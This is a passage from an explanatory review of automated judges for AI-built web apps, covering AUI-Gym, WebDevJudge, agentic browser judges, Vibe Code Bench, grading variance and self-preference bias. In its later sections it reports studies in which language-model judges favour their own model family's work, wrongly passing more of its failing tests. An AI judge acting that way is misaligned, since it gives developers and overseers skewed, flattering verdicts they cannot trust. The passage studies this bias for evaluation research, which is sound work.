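The redesigns made apps by the two weaker coding models much easier for the agent to use, but had almost no effect on GPT-5's. GPT-4o's apps also lost some of their functions.

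Lin and colleagues credit plainer styling, higher contrast and simpler layouts for the improvement. However, in their redesign prompt they had asked for a simple colour scheme, such as black text on white, with no decorative animations, gradients or shadows, and had written that the goal was "not human aesthetics". The plain look therefore came partly from the instructions, and the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the other changes.

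### Is an app that is easy for an agent easy for people?

Some of the changes would probably help people too. The redesigned apps had more clearly outlined buttons and needed less scrolling, and a light-show app gained buttons for adjusting values that previously had only sliders. But the original request for that app was for a "vibrant and dynamic" interface, and a user who wanted that would not be happy with black text on a white page. Lin and colleagues didn't test any of the redesigns with human users.

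There are also tasks that are easy for people and hard for agents. AppEvalPilot struggled to test whether pressing a key made a spaceship in a game fire, because the scene had changed by the time it acted. Conversely, AppEvalPilot reads the accessibility tree, so it might find a button whose text is so faint that most people would overlook it.

An agent's success is good evidence that a feature works, but weaker evidence that people will find it easy to use. Its failure is harder to interpret, because an agent can fail at a task that the app supports. In AUI-Gym, the agent completed only about a third of the tasks that GPT-5's original apps supported, and people would very likely have completed more. A developer could raise an app's score by simplifying it until the agent succeeded, without making it better for its users.

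## WebDevJudge: predicting which of two web pages experts prefer

A page that works isn't always the one people prefer. *WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, describes a public website of the same name that collects people's preferences. A user asks for a web application, two language models each build one, and the user votes for the better result or for a tie. The site uses the votes to rank the models.

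*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a test for automated judges, built from a published set of these votes. The judge receives a request and two pages, and predicts whether experts preferred the first, the second or neither. The best plain judge was right for 70.3% of the pairs, compared with 84.6% for human raters. An agent that clicked through the pages was right for only 60.6%.

### From 10,501 votes to 654 pairs

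Most of the original votes didn't make it into the test.

| Step | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Published votes | 10,501 |
| Drop requests that repeat another word for word | 6,730 |
| Drop unsafe or unclear requests and those that need little interaction | 2,460 |
| Drop pages whose screenshot shows a failure | 1,814 |
| Drop pages whose server returns an error | 1,713 |
| Draw a sample | 700 |
| Drop remaining harmful or broken cases by hand | 654 |

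Many requests were repeats because the site's main screen offers sample prompts, which account for a large share of the votes, according to Arena. Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored each request from 0 to 10 for how much interaction it implied, and only those scoring at least 8 stayed. The scoring instructions give a WhatsApp clone a 9 and a site for selling craft chocolate bars a 5.

Removing pages that fail to load makes the test harder, since those are the easiest to reject. It also means the results apply to requests for fairly interactive pages where both models produced something that runs.

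Li and colleagues also replaced the original votes. Two members of the team, both with a background in software engineering, used the live pages and labelled the pairs again. They preferred the first page in 269 pairs and the second in 276, and judged 109 to be ties.

### What the rubric changed

In a trial on 100 pairs, the two annotators worked without a rubric. They agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs and with the original voters on only 53%. Li and colleagues concluded that the task needed a more structured standard and introduced a rubric tree for each request, with three branches:

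- Intention covers the purpose of the page, such as "a web page for book reviews".
- Static quality covers what should be visible, such as a field for the book's rating.
- Dynamic behaviour covers what the user can do, such as typing text into the review box.

A tree has about 30 pass-or-fail leaves on average, and more than half of them concern static quality. Writing a tree by hand took about 20 minutes, so Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote most of them from the requests. The next table shows how often raters agreed, first on all pairs and then with ties left out.

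| Raters | All pairs | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Annotators and original voters, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Annotators with hand-written rubrics | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Annotators with model-written rubrics | 90.0% | 95.1% |

The last column suggests that the annotators rarely chose opposite winners, even without a rubric. If it covers the pairs for which neither annotator chose a tie, they chose opposite winners in at most six of their 35 disagreements. In the rest, one annotator chose a tie and the other had a preference. Most of the improvement therefore came from settling when to call a tie. The annotation guidelines also helped with this by instructing annotators to state a preference whenever there was an important and noticeable difference, to put working functions before looks unless the request was about design, and to use the rubric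 to decide hard cases.

The rubric seems to have narrowed the question more than it made the raters more accurate. Two people who go through the same 30 criteria will agree more often, whether or not the user cared about those criteria. Showing that accuracy improved would require the labels made with the rubric to match some outside standard better than the earlier labels did. The original votes could serve as that standard, but Li and colleagues report no comparison with them.

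There are reasons to distrust the votes, since each comes from a single person with unknown standards and nobody checked it. But a voter who wrote the request knows what they wanted, while the experts had to infer it. Voters who clicked on a sample prompt don't have this advantage. By the same calculation as before, experts and voters chose opposite winners in up to 15 of the 100 trial pairs. The final labels are a consistent measure of how well a page satisfies a detailed reading of the request, but probably a worse measure of which page the user would have picked.

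### How the judges did

The plain judges received the request, the code and, if the model could read images, a screenshot of the opening view. They scored each page from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria for functionality, appearance, code quality and interactivity. In pairwise comparison they scored both pages in one answer, and in pointwise grading they scored them separately. The page with the higher total won, unless the totals differed by one point or less, which counted as a tie.

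The agentic judge had a design similar to AppEvalPilot's. UI-TARS-1.5, a ByteDance model that operates software from screenshots, checked one page at a time against the rubric, and the page's score was the weighted share of criteria it passed.

| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise | Pairwise, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% | 83.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 59.2% | 70.2% | 82.2% |
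| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9% | 69.0% | 80.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.8% | 76.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the pages | 60.6% | – | – |
| Human raters | – | 84.6% | – |
| Always choosing the second page | 42.2% | 42.2% | 50.6% |

The published rates imply that GPT-4.1 recognized only five of the 109 ties. The other 104, where it named a winner and the experts saw none, make up more than half of its 194 mistakes. The human raters' lead of 14 points amounts to 93 pairs, so ties could explain much of it. Before they had a rubric, the two annotators also disagreed more about ties than about any other verdict. When the experts did prefer one page, a plain judge was already right about five times in six.

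The judges relied mainly on code. GPT-4.1 reached 69.6% with the code alone and 60.6% with the screenshot alone. But an opening screenshot can't show what happens after a click, so the comparison is a weak test of how useful visual evidence could be.

### Why comparing works better than scoring

Pairwise comparison beat pointwise grading by more than eight points on average. Suppose a judge grades one page by itself and gives it 50 of the 65 possible points. It then grades a slightly better page and gives it 48 because it applied a stricter standard for a 4, so the worse page wins. A judge that sees both pages at once is more likely to hold them to the same standard, and any harshness affects both.

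*Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration* (2025) found a similar pattern: judges ranked programs decently but systematically scored them too low. Harsh scoring can change which of two pages scores higher only if the harshness varies from one page to the next. In WebDevJudge, different models generally agreed with one another on more than 75% of pairs when they compared the two pages directly, but on only 50% to 65% when they scored each page separately.

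Asking judges smaller questions reduces the problem. When they marked the rubric's leaves as pass or fail instead of using the five-point scale, GPT-4.1's pointwise agreement rose from 60.9% to 65.0%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 59.9% to 66.3%. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) compared two pointwise judges on 200 WebDev Arena votes without ties. The judge that scored several dimensions agreed with the voters 43.3% more often, in relative terms, than the one that gave a single score, partly because coarse scores produce more draws. Criteria made little difference in pairwise comparison, where Claude 4 Sonnet reached 70.0% agreement without any and 70.2% with the 13 criteria.

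The fairest comparison for UI-TARS is therefore with plain judges that also used the rubric on one page at a time. In that comparison, it trailed GPT-4.1 by about four points and DeepSeek-V3 by about six. WebDevJudge did not test UI-TARS in pairwise comparison, so its 60.6% and GPT-4.1's 70.3% come from different judges using different methods.

### The order of the pages

The order in which two options are shown can change which one a judge prefers, as Wang and colleagues found for programming tasks. Li and colleagues asked three models directly which of two pages they preferred, then swapped the pages and asked again.

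| Judge | Verdict changed | Favoured the first page | Favoured the second page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 0.9% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.9% | 11.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 10.4% | 5.7% | 4.7% |

GPT-4.1 strongly favored whichever page came second, and DeepSeek-V3 whichever came first. Adding the 13 criteria and an instruction to avoid position bias reduced the share of verdicts that GPT-4.1 changed when the pages were swapped, but only to 14.8%. Total agreement with experts doesn't show this bias, because it differed by at most 1.5 points between the two orders. Swapping the pages made a judge disagree with experts on some pairs it had agreed on, but agree on roughly as many others.

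A common remedy is to ask twice and call the pair a tie if the answers conflict. With the 13 criteria, this lowered GPT-4.1's agreement from 70.3% to 68.3% and Claude 4 Sonnet's from 70.2% to 68.3%. It didn't help because, among the pairs with conflicting answers, ties between equally good pages were no more common than wins or losses.

Other models have this problem too. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) tested 26 judges on programming tasks and found that all were sensitive to changes such as reordered answers, renamed variables and misleading comments.

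### Different words for the same feature

Judging open-ended tasks requires recognizing when different features serve the same function, and both plain judges and agents made basic mistakes at this. In one case, the rubric required a row of stars for rating a category called "Demonstration", and the page had one labeled "Presentation". The human rater accepted it, but a plain judge and the agent both rejected it, although their instructions were to count features with different wording.

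The rubric may have partly caused this false fail, because the model that wrote the trees sometimes turned a general request for categories into a requirement for specific ones. A judge has to check the original request to see whether the user asked for "Demonstration" by name. If so, the strict verdict is easier to defend. Otherwise, rejecting "Presentation" penalizes the developer for failing to guess the rubric's wording.

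Not every model failed this way, even in 2025. In a similar case involving a category called "Organization", GPT-4.1 accepted the page's equivalent, while DeepSeek-R1 and UI-TARS did not.

### What the agent got wrong

Li and colleagues attribute the agent's poor result to problems with planning and execution. Users' requests are often vague, so a test plan can be too general to distinguish two pages, or so specific that a page fails over a trivial difference. In this experiment the plan was the rubric tree, and the human annotators had the same kind of tree. They evidently handled its flaws better, perhaps because they had instructions not to demand literal matches.

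Execution means finding and operating the right part of the page. The agent had at most 5 steps for a simple interaction and 15 for a complex one. In one case it overlooked a "regenerate" control in the screenshot and concluded that the page couldn't do the task.

To study such mistakes separately, Li and colleagues built a unit test, WebDevJudge-Unit, with 502 tasks on pages for 105 of the requests. Each task has an expected result and a human verdict on whether the page can produce it. For example, one task is to click the "Market" tab and see a list of cryptocurrencies, but the page has no such tab. According to the human verdicts, 279 of the tasks could be done and 223 could not. The counts of mistakes below are calculated from the published rates.

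| Judge | Precision | Recall | False fails | False passes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5, using the page | 82.4% | 70.3% | 83 | 42 | 75.1% |
| GPT-4.1, reading the code | 72.1% | 90.0% | 28 | 97 | 75.1% |

Precision and recall here refer to tasks that work. The two judges were equally accurate, with 125 mistakes each, but they tended to make opposite kinds of mistakes. GPT-4.1 could usually find the code for a feature but couldn't check that it worked, so it passed 43% of the tasks that fail. UI-TARS was right more often when it reported success, but it marked 30% of the tasks that work as failures.

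Errors of this size make comparisons unreliable. Suppose one page has ten working features and another has eight working features and two broken ones. If UI-TARS makes independent mistakes at the rates above, it will give the better page the higher count only 61% of the time. It will call a tie 17% of the time and prefer the worse page 22% of the time.

### Accepting what either judge accepts

Because the two judges have opposite weaknesses, Li and colleagues tried combining them. The plain judge alone decided the intention and static criteria, while a dynamic criterion passed if either the plain judge or the agent accepted it. Pointwise agreement with the experts rose from 65.0% to 66.2% for GPT-4.1 and from 66.3% to 67.6% for DeepSeek-V3, a gain of about eight of the 654 pairs for each.

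The small gain is unsurprising, since the rule removes false fails but keeps every false pass that either judge makes. If the two judges' mistakes on the unit test were independent, the rule would leave only about eight false fails but produce about 121 false passes, for an accuracy of 74%, slightly below that of either judge alone. Requiring both judges to accept would give about 103 false fails and 18 false passes, for an accuracy of 76%. Neither rule makes much use of why the judges disagree. If GPT-4.1 finds the code for a button that the agent couldn't see, it makes sense to send the agent back to look for the button.

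### Tests of newer agents

Simply replacing UI-TARS-1.5, which dates from 2025, with a newer, stronger model made little difference on the unit test. Hong and colleagues ran the benchmark's UI-TARS agent on Claude Opus 4.6 and obtained 74.5% accuracy. AppEvalPilot, which had reached 92% in its developers' own test, scored 74.1% with the same model. Both still produced more than 100 false fails.

Investigating failures helped more. AppEvalPilot was 69.9% accurate with the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, and two rounds of DiagEval raised its accuracy to 78.3%. False fails fell from 114 to 46, while false passes rose from 37 to 63. Two plain reruns corrected only 28% of the false fails, compared with 60% for DiagEval, which suggests that the agent tended to repeat its mistakes.

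Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test of preferences in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*. They used 6,858 pairs of pages with votes collected in July 2026 on Code Arena, the system that now powers LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard*. They removed ties and kept only votes from users who had spent between one and ten minutes with the pages. An agent took up to 30 actions on each page, and the judge then compared the two pages using the code, a screenshot and a recording of the agent's session.

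Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the voters 65.6% of the time when judging from code alone, 67.6% with a screenshot added, and 69.1% with the recording as well. For GPT 5.6 Luna, none of the additions made a statistically significant difference. Averaged over the judges tested, the recordings helped most for simulations and games, where a still image shows the least.

The agent's evidence therefore helped one judge and did not clearly harm the other. Newer models may be part of the reason, but the design also differs. In WebDevJudge, the agent scored each page separately and without the code. In this test, the judge compared the two pages directly and used the agent's recording alongside the code, so a failed click didn't necessarily determine the verdict.

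The 69.1% agreement is lower than GPT-4.1's 83.5% on untied pairs in WebDevJudge, but these judges had to predict users' votes, which even the experts in the earlier trial matched on only 77.4% of untied pairs. The pages and users were different, so 77.4% isn't a strict ceiling, but it is a more realistic point of comparison than 100%.

Chi and colleagues also tested judges on 412 requirements for games, derived from users' complaints and checked by hand. An agent on GPT 5.6 Sol that played the games recognized 71.1% of the requirements they failed to meet, compared with 63.0% for an agent that only read the code. For requirements the games met, the rates were 92.1% and 91.0%. Averaging each agent's two rates gives the reported overall accuracies of 81.6% and 77.0%. UI-TARS had been much worse than a code reader at recognizing features that work. The newer agent didn't have that drawback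 and found more faults than the code reader, but it still missed more than a quarter of them.

### The survey's comparison of judges

You et al. compared five agentic judges with three non-agentic ones on three shared test sets. Each set contains pairs of finished answers, mostly to questions about general knowledge, mathematics, code or safety, and the judge must pick the better answer in each pair. The table gives the range of accuracy for each group of judges.

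| Test set | Agentic judges | Non-agentic judges |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 52.0%–89.1% | 80.1%–86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 50.2%–83.7% | 70.4%–73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 44.8%–66.7% | 64.6%–67.7% |

The agentic judge TIR-Judge scored highest on the first two sets and close to the highest on the third. Most of the other agentic judges did worse than all three non-agentic judges on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The judges run on different underlying models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of gathering evidence.

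These sets also give an agent little to do, because the answers are complete texts and the judge can often decide by reading them carefully. You et al. caution that such comparisons only partly capture the ability to seek evidence, and call for benchmarks designed to measure it.

### Ranking models and judging single pages

*ArtifactsBench*, by Tencent's Hunyuan team (2025), reports 94.4% consistency with WebDev Arena, which seems to conflict with the modest results in WebDevJudge. The benchmark has 1,825 tasks, including web pages, games and simulations. A script runs each program and takes three screenshots, before, during and after an interaction. Gemini 2.5 Pro then uses the screenshots and the code to score the program on a ten-item checklist.

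The 94.4% figure measures how closely the two rankings of models agree, not how closely verdicts on single pages agree. It comes from adding up how many places each model moves between the rankings and comparing that total with the largest possible total. With 12 models, for example, two swaps between neighbours would give 94.4%. WebBench, an older benchmark, reached 69.4% on the same measure.

A judge can rank two models correctly even when many of its verdicts are wrong. Suppose models A and B each answer 1,000 requests, and voters prefer A's page 600 times and B's 400 times. Two judges each agree with the voters on 70% of the pairs.

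| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Pairs that match the voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 600 | 400 | – |
| Judge with scattered mistakes | 540 | 460 | 700 |
| Judge whose mistakes all favour B | 300 | 700 | 700 |

The first judge gets 30% of A's wins and 30% of B's wins wrong. Most of these mistakes cancel out, so A still comes first, although its lead falls from 200 to 80. With 100 requests instead of 1,000, the lead would be eight, and chance could easily reverse it. The second judge has the same item-level agreement but ranks B above A. System-level agreement therefore depends on both how many mistakes a judge makes and whether they favour particular models.

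*ArtifactsBench* shows a mild lean of this kind, ranking o3-mini slightly higher than the voters do. The paper attributes this to the model's strength in code qualities that voters may undervalue. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), judges' rankings of eight models had Spearman correlations of 0.81 to 0.91 with human rankings, but the judges agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of single comparisons.

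The Hunyuan team also checked single comparisons, using 280 requests with answers from six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices matched those of front-end engineers on up to 90.95% of the pairs, much higher than the 70.3% in WebDevJudge. Part of the gap could come from easier pairs, if the six models varied widely in ability. The team also used this study to choose its judge, so the highest figure may be slightly inflated.

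The screenshots probably helped too. Gemini's agreement rose from 79.1% without screenshots to 87.1% with one. In WebDevJudge, adding a screenshot of the opening view to the code improved GPT-4.1's pairwise agreement by less than one point. *ArtifactsBench* acknowledges that three images may miss faults in longer interactions, such as multi-step workflows or game physics.

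## Vibe Code Bench: fixed test steps and the choice of judge model

Vibe Code Bench, from the evaluation company Vals AI, has an agent work through sequences of actions in the running app. This can check things that three screenshots can't show, like whether a deleted post is still listed on its author's profile. The agent follows steps that people reviewed in advance, whereas AppEvalPilot writes its own tests. Vals AI launched the benchmark in November 2025, and its researchers published a paper about it in March 2026. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers on 86.4% of steps, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.2.

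### Written steps for an unknown app

The benchmark has 100 specifications, each less than a page long. One describes Zeeter, a social network for posts of up to 280 characters. Every specification comes with a set of workflows, and each workflow is a list of substeps that the agent marks as pass or fail. In total there are 964 workflows and 10,131 substeps. In one Zeeter workflow, the agent has to:

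1. sign up with a given username, email and password
2. publish a post that reads "Original Zeeter message"
3. change the text to "Updated Zeeter message" and save it
4. check that the post shows only the new text
5. delete the post
6. check that it has gone from the home feed
7. open the author's public profile
8. check that the post has gone from there too

Language models suggested the first ideas for apps. According to Vals AI's *Vibe Code Bench v1.1.1* (2026), product managers and software engineers then reviewed the specifications, and engineers checked each test three times.

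The steps don't say where the delete button is or what its label should be, so the agent, which runs on the open-source tool Browser Use, has to find it on the screen. In *Behind the Scenes of Vibe Code Bench*, Krishnan (2025) explains that the team first hoped to use unit tests, but a request that dictated the names those tests rely on would no longer resemble one from a real user. The team also tried having a model write unit tests or browser scripts after seeing the finished code, but decided that the agent was enough by itself.

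### What the benchmark still fixes

The specifications don't name any technology, but the accompanying instructions require every app to use React, a common framework for web pages, and Supabase, a ready-made service for databases and logins. Users never see these choices, so requiring them does little harm to the grading. However, the results cover only one kind of web app.

Some steps also check for features that the specification doesn't clearly require. In another Zeeter workflow, the agent edits a profile and checks that the app shows a success message. The specification says that members can update their profiles but doesn't mention a message, so an app that saves the changes silently would fail. In a third workflow, the agent publishes two posts, likes the older one and checks that it comes first under "Trending". An app that gave more weight to recent posts might reasonably put the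 newer one first.

The original pass rule treats these two cases differently. A workflow passes if at least 90% of its substeps succeed. The profile workflow has six substeps, so one failed substep leaves it at 83% and it fails. The trending workflow has ten, so it can fail the disputed check and still pass with exactly 90%. An app's score is the share of its workflows that pass, and a model's score is the average over its apps.

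Under this rule, a workflow can also pass despite a real fault. One 11-step workflow tests whether following a member updates the feed and sends that member a notification. Most of the steps are preparation, such as signing in and out, and only the last one checks the notification. If notifications don't work, the workflow still passes with 10 of 11 substeps. Krishnan says the team chose the 90% threshold because human testers agreed with one another about that often. Some tolerance for grading errors makes sense, but under this rule a missing feature counts the same as a judge's mistake.

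### How the judges compared with people

For the agreement study, the researchers chose six specifications and had three models build each one, producing 18 apps and 1,401 substeps. Two of three human reviewers tested each app by hand, without access to the code. Four models then did the same job, each acting as the agent. The table shows how often each pair of raters gave the same verdict.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C | All reviewers |
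|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 86.0% | 86.2% | 86.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.4% | 84.5% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | 33.5% | 31.8% | 36.1% |
| Reviewer A | – | 93.6% | 88.6% | – |
| Reviewer B | 93.6% | – | 91.4% | – |
| Reviewer C | 88.6% | 91.4% | – | – |

The best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with people almost as often as they agreed with one another. It disagreed with them on about 14% of substeps, compared with 6% to 11% between people. Some of the judge's disagreements were probably due to human mistakes. Krishnan reports that the agent was often more persistent than the testers and found working features that they had marked as missing. Vibe Code Bench doesn't include pass rates for the raters, so Cohen's kappa can't be calculated.

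*vibench*, a similar benchmark with a different browser-based evaluator, reports much higher agreement with human experts, 99% over 1,082 steps. Vibe Code Bench's reviewers agreed with each other less often than that, so the difference probably reflects clearer steps or a more careful human standard as well as a better evaluator.

### What agreement of 36% means

A judge that tossed a coin for every substep would be expected to agree with anyone half the time. For two raters who pass shares p and q of the substeps, the chance agreement used in Cohen's kappa is

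pₑ = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + ½(2p − 1)(2q − 1)

For the coin, p is ½, so the last term disappears and q makes no difference. Agreement far below one half over hundreds of substeps therefore has a systematic cause. The judge may tend to reverse the verdicts, failing features that work, or one rater may pass most substeps while the other fails most. For example, if people pass 65 of 100 substeps and a judge fails all 100, they agree on 35. That judge's kappa is 0, which means its verdicts are uninformative rather than reversed.

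The second explanation fits GPT-5.2 better. Its agreement with the other three models was also between 33% and 39%, as it would be if it marked nearly every substep as failed and they marked about a third as failed. Neither the researchers nor the current version of the benchmark's web page explains the result. GPT-5.2 was the third-best of the 16 models at building the apps and regularly tested its own work in a browser, so it could probably recognize a working page.

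A technical problem seems more likely. The paper's appendix lists the judge's settings only for Claude Sonnet 4.5, including a 90-second limit on each model call. If GPT-5.2 had the same limit and reasoned for longer, many of its calls would have timed out, and the system might have counted those substeps as failures. This is speculation, but whatever the cause, the 36.1% reflects both the model and the testing software, so it is weak evidence about GPT-5.2's judgment. It is still good evidence that a team should check any new judge against people in the exact setup it plans to use.

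### Grading the same app again, or building a new one

The researchers also measured how much scores vary by chance, using six specifications and three builder models. In one experiment, each model built every app five times, and the judge graded each build once. In the other, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded a single build of every app five times. The figures after ± are standard errors, and the last column is calculated from them.

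| Builder | Five fresh builds | One build, five gradings | Variance due to building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.4% ± 3.5 | 37.6% ± 1.0 | 92% |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6% ± 4.0 | 51.3% ± 1.2 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47.7% ± 5.0 | 45.7% ± 3.0 | 64% |

The paper calculates these shares as 92.5%, 92.1% and 73.5% by squaring the two standard errors and dividing the first square by the sum of both squares. But the spread among fresh builds includes some grading noise, because the judge graded each build. Subtracting that noise barely changes the shares for the first two models and lowers the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64%.

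Fresh builds vary so much because one early mistake can ruin a whole app. All ten Zeeter workflows begin by signing up, so if the sign-up form is broken, nearly everything after it fails. Testing the same app again hardly changes the score, but if the model builds the app again, the form may work. In the full benchmark, apps built by GPT-5.3-Codex, the best model in March, most often scored either below 12.5% or above 87.5%.

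This also helps explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37.6% on a single set of builds when its average over five sets was 19.4%. With only six apps, one that goes from completely broken to fully working raises the average by 16.7 points, so two lucky builds could account for the whole gap. The score was still unusually high. If the standard error describes five sets of six apps, single-set scores typically varied by about eight points, and this one was 18 points above the average. The researchers don't say how they selected the builds for repeated grading.

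The small standard error of 1.0 shows that the judge gave nearly the same score each time. It is almost no evidence of how well Gemini usually builds apps, and a team that wants to measure that should run more builds before it runs more gradings.

### How often single verdicts change

An average can stay stable even when many individual verdicts change. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare each of 29 pairs of answers 50 times. The pairs covered writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects.

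The flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. If a judge prefers the first answer 40 times and the second 10 times, the flip rate is 20%, and two of those verdicts chosen at random will conflict about a third of the time. The flip rate averaged 13.6% across pairs, but it was about 5% or less for half of them and above 20% for 28%. On average, a majority vote needed 11 runs to have a 95% chance of matching the result of all 50.

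These rates are probably higher than those of a judge that tests software. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality, and the judges gave the two sets of answers average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. A judge can more easily be consistent about whether a post has disappeared than about which of two similar answers is better. The order of the answers also varied between runs, so some of the flips may come from position bias. Vibe Code Bench has no published flip rate for substeps, but the six apps were graded repeatedly. The score from a single grading typically varied by two or three points for apps built by Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and by nearly seven for those built by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

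### Why repetition doesn't correct a judge

Averaging repeated gradings removes only random errors. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, express this as a formula for the variance of a model's benchmark score:

Var = σ_α²/n + σ_β²/(nm) + σ_ε²/(nmK) + (σ_γ²/K) × (K_tot − K)/(K_tot − 1)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number of fresh outputs for each task, and K is the number of judges drawn from a panel of K_tot. The first term reflects differences between tasks, the second differences between outputs for the same task, and the third leftover noise. The last term reflects some judges being more generous than others. Adding tasks and outputs reduces the first three terms but not the last, which only more judges can reduce.

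The choice of judge can have a large effect. Zhu and colleagues had five models grade one another on MT-Bench, a set of 80 chat questions. For Gemini 3 Flash, with one output per question and one judge, the first three terms add up to 0.013 and the last, for the choice of judge, is 0.435, or 97% of the variance in its score.

The judges also ranked the models differently. When one judge graded everything, the top model differed from the panel's choice in 51% of repeated samples. Rotating the five judges from one output to the next cost the same and reduced that share to 20%. On a benchmark of mental-health support, a single judge changed the winner in only 20% of samples, so the problem depends on the task. The panel's average is itself a judgment by models rather than humans, and it would keep any bias that all five judges share.

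Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge in Vibe Code Bench would probably matter less, since the two models agreed on 86.5% of substeps. Replacing it with GPT-5.2 in the March setup would have made the scores meaningless.

### A Claude judge and Claude's apps

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded apps by other Claude models and by their competitors. It may have favored the Claude models even though GPT-5.3-Codex came first in March with 61.8%, because the Claude models might have scored even lower with a different judge. A direct test would compare how often the judge wrongly passes substeps in apps by Claude models and in other apps. The agreement study included six apps by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the researchers report only the combined results for all 18 apps.

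The closest evidence comes from Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They took programs that 12 models had written for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and asked the same 12 models to predict which tests each program would pass. Running the tests gave the right answers. They then calculated, for each judge,

ratio = (share of its own failed tests that it wrongly passed) / (average share for unrelated models)

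A ratio of 1 means no favouritism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78 for its own programs and 1.62 for those by Claude Haiku 4.5, both clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio for its own programs was about 20, but it made so few mistakes overall that a handful could produce a large ratio.

Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of the failing substeps in other companies' apps. With a ratio of 1.62, it would wrongly pass 8.1% of those in apps from its own family. If 40% of the substeps in its family's apps fail, the higher rate would add 0.40 × 3.1, or about 1.2 percentage points, to the family's score. That wouldn't make a poor model look good, but it could change the order of two models with similar scores.

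However, the bias varied across tasks. On IFEval, which checks simple instructions such as avoiding commas, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio for its own answers was 0.98 with default settings. When Pombal and colleagues set its reasoning effort to low, medium or high, the ratio was around 1.6. On medical conversations, the ratio was 0.93.

Some apparent favouritism may come from the judge's uncertainty about the correct answer. A model that gets a question wrong will often struggle to judge answers to it, so it may accept its own wrong answer even if it has no bias towards its own work. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong one from another model. The judges often preferred that one too. In reproductions of four earlier studies, this uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6%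 of the measured self-preference, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

That study used pairwise comparisons and mostly older models, so it doesn't overturn the finding about Claude. Pombal and colleagues also accounted for difficulty by comparing programs within groups that the 12 judges found about equally hard to grade. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio stayed between 1.3 and 2.8 in every group.

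Newer studies disagree about which models are biased and whether they favour or penalise their own families. *UXBench* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured AI assistant responses from their own families, while Claude Opus 4.7 was harder on Claude models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked medical answers from their own family an average of 1.27 places higher, out of eight, than other judges did. But *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no sign of self-preference when GPT 5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 graded each other's written answers with a rubric.

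A browser agent has less opportunity for favouritism than most of these judges. It doesn't read the code, where a model might recognize its own style or repeat its own mistakes in reasoning, and it can see whether a post has disappeared. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that self-preference disappeared when judges didn't know who made the work, but that labelling work as the judge's own raised its score even if the label was false. Any bias in Vibe Code Bench is therefore probably smaller than the ratio of 1.62 suggests, though nobody has published a measurement.

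### The current judge and leaderboard

Vals AI changed the grading on 23 November 2026, in version 1.1.1. A newer and faster model now operates the browser, and a second model checks each failure against the screenshots and the record of the agent's actions. A failure counts only if they support it. Like DiagEval, the new system does not recheck passes, so false passes remain.

The new version also requires every substep to succeed, so the app with no notifications would fail that workflow. Vals AI removed or rewrote steps that were impossible or ambiguous, and says each remaining check follows from the specification. Grading an app costs about $2, compared with the $10 to $20 Krishnan reported in 2025.

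Vals AI applied the new grading to apps that the models had already built, so any change in those scores came from the grading alone. Scores fell across the board, which the company attributes to the stricter pass rule. These were the top ten models on 3 December 2026:

| Rank | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.5% |
| 2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80.9% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 80.2% |
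| 4 | GPT-6.2 Sol | 79.5% |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.7% |
| 6 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 78.6% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 78.5% |
| 8 | GPT-6 Astra | 77.5% |
| 9 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 76.6% |
| 10 | MiniMax-M4 | 76.4% |

The best score in March was 61.8% under the more lenient rule, so models have clearly improved. The exact ranking is less certain, because second and tenth place are only 4.5 points apart and some models had standard errors of more than three points in March.

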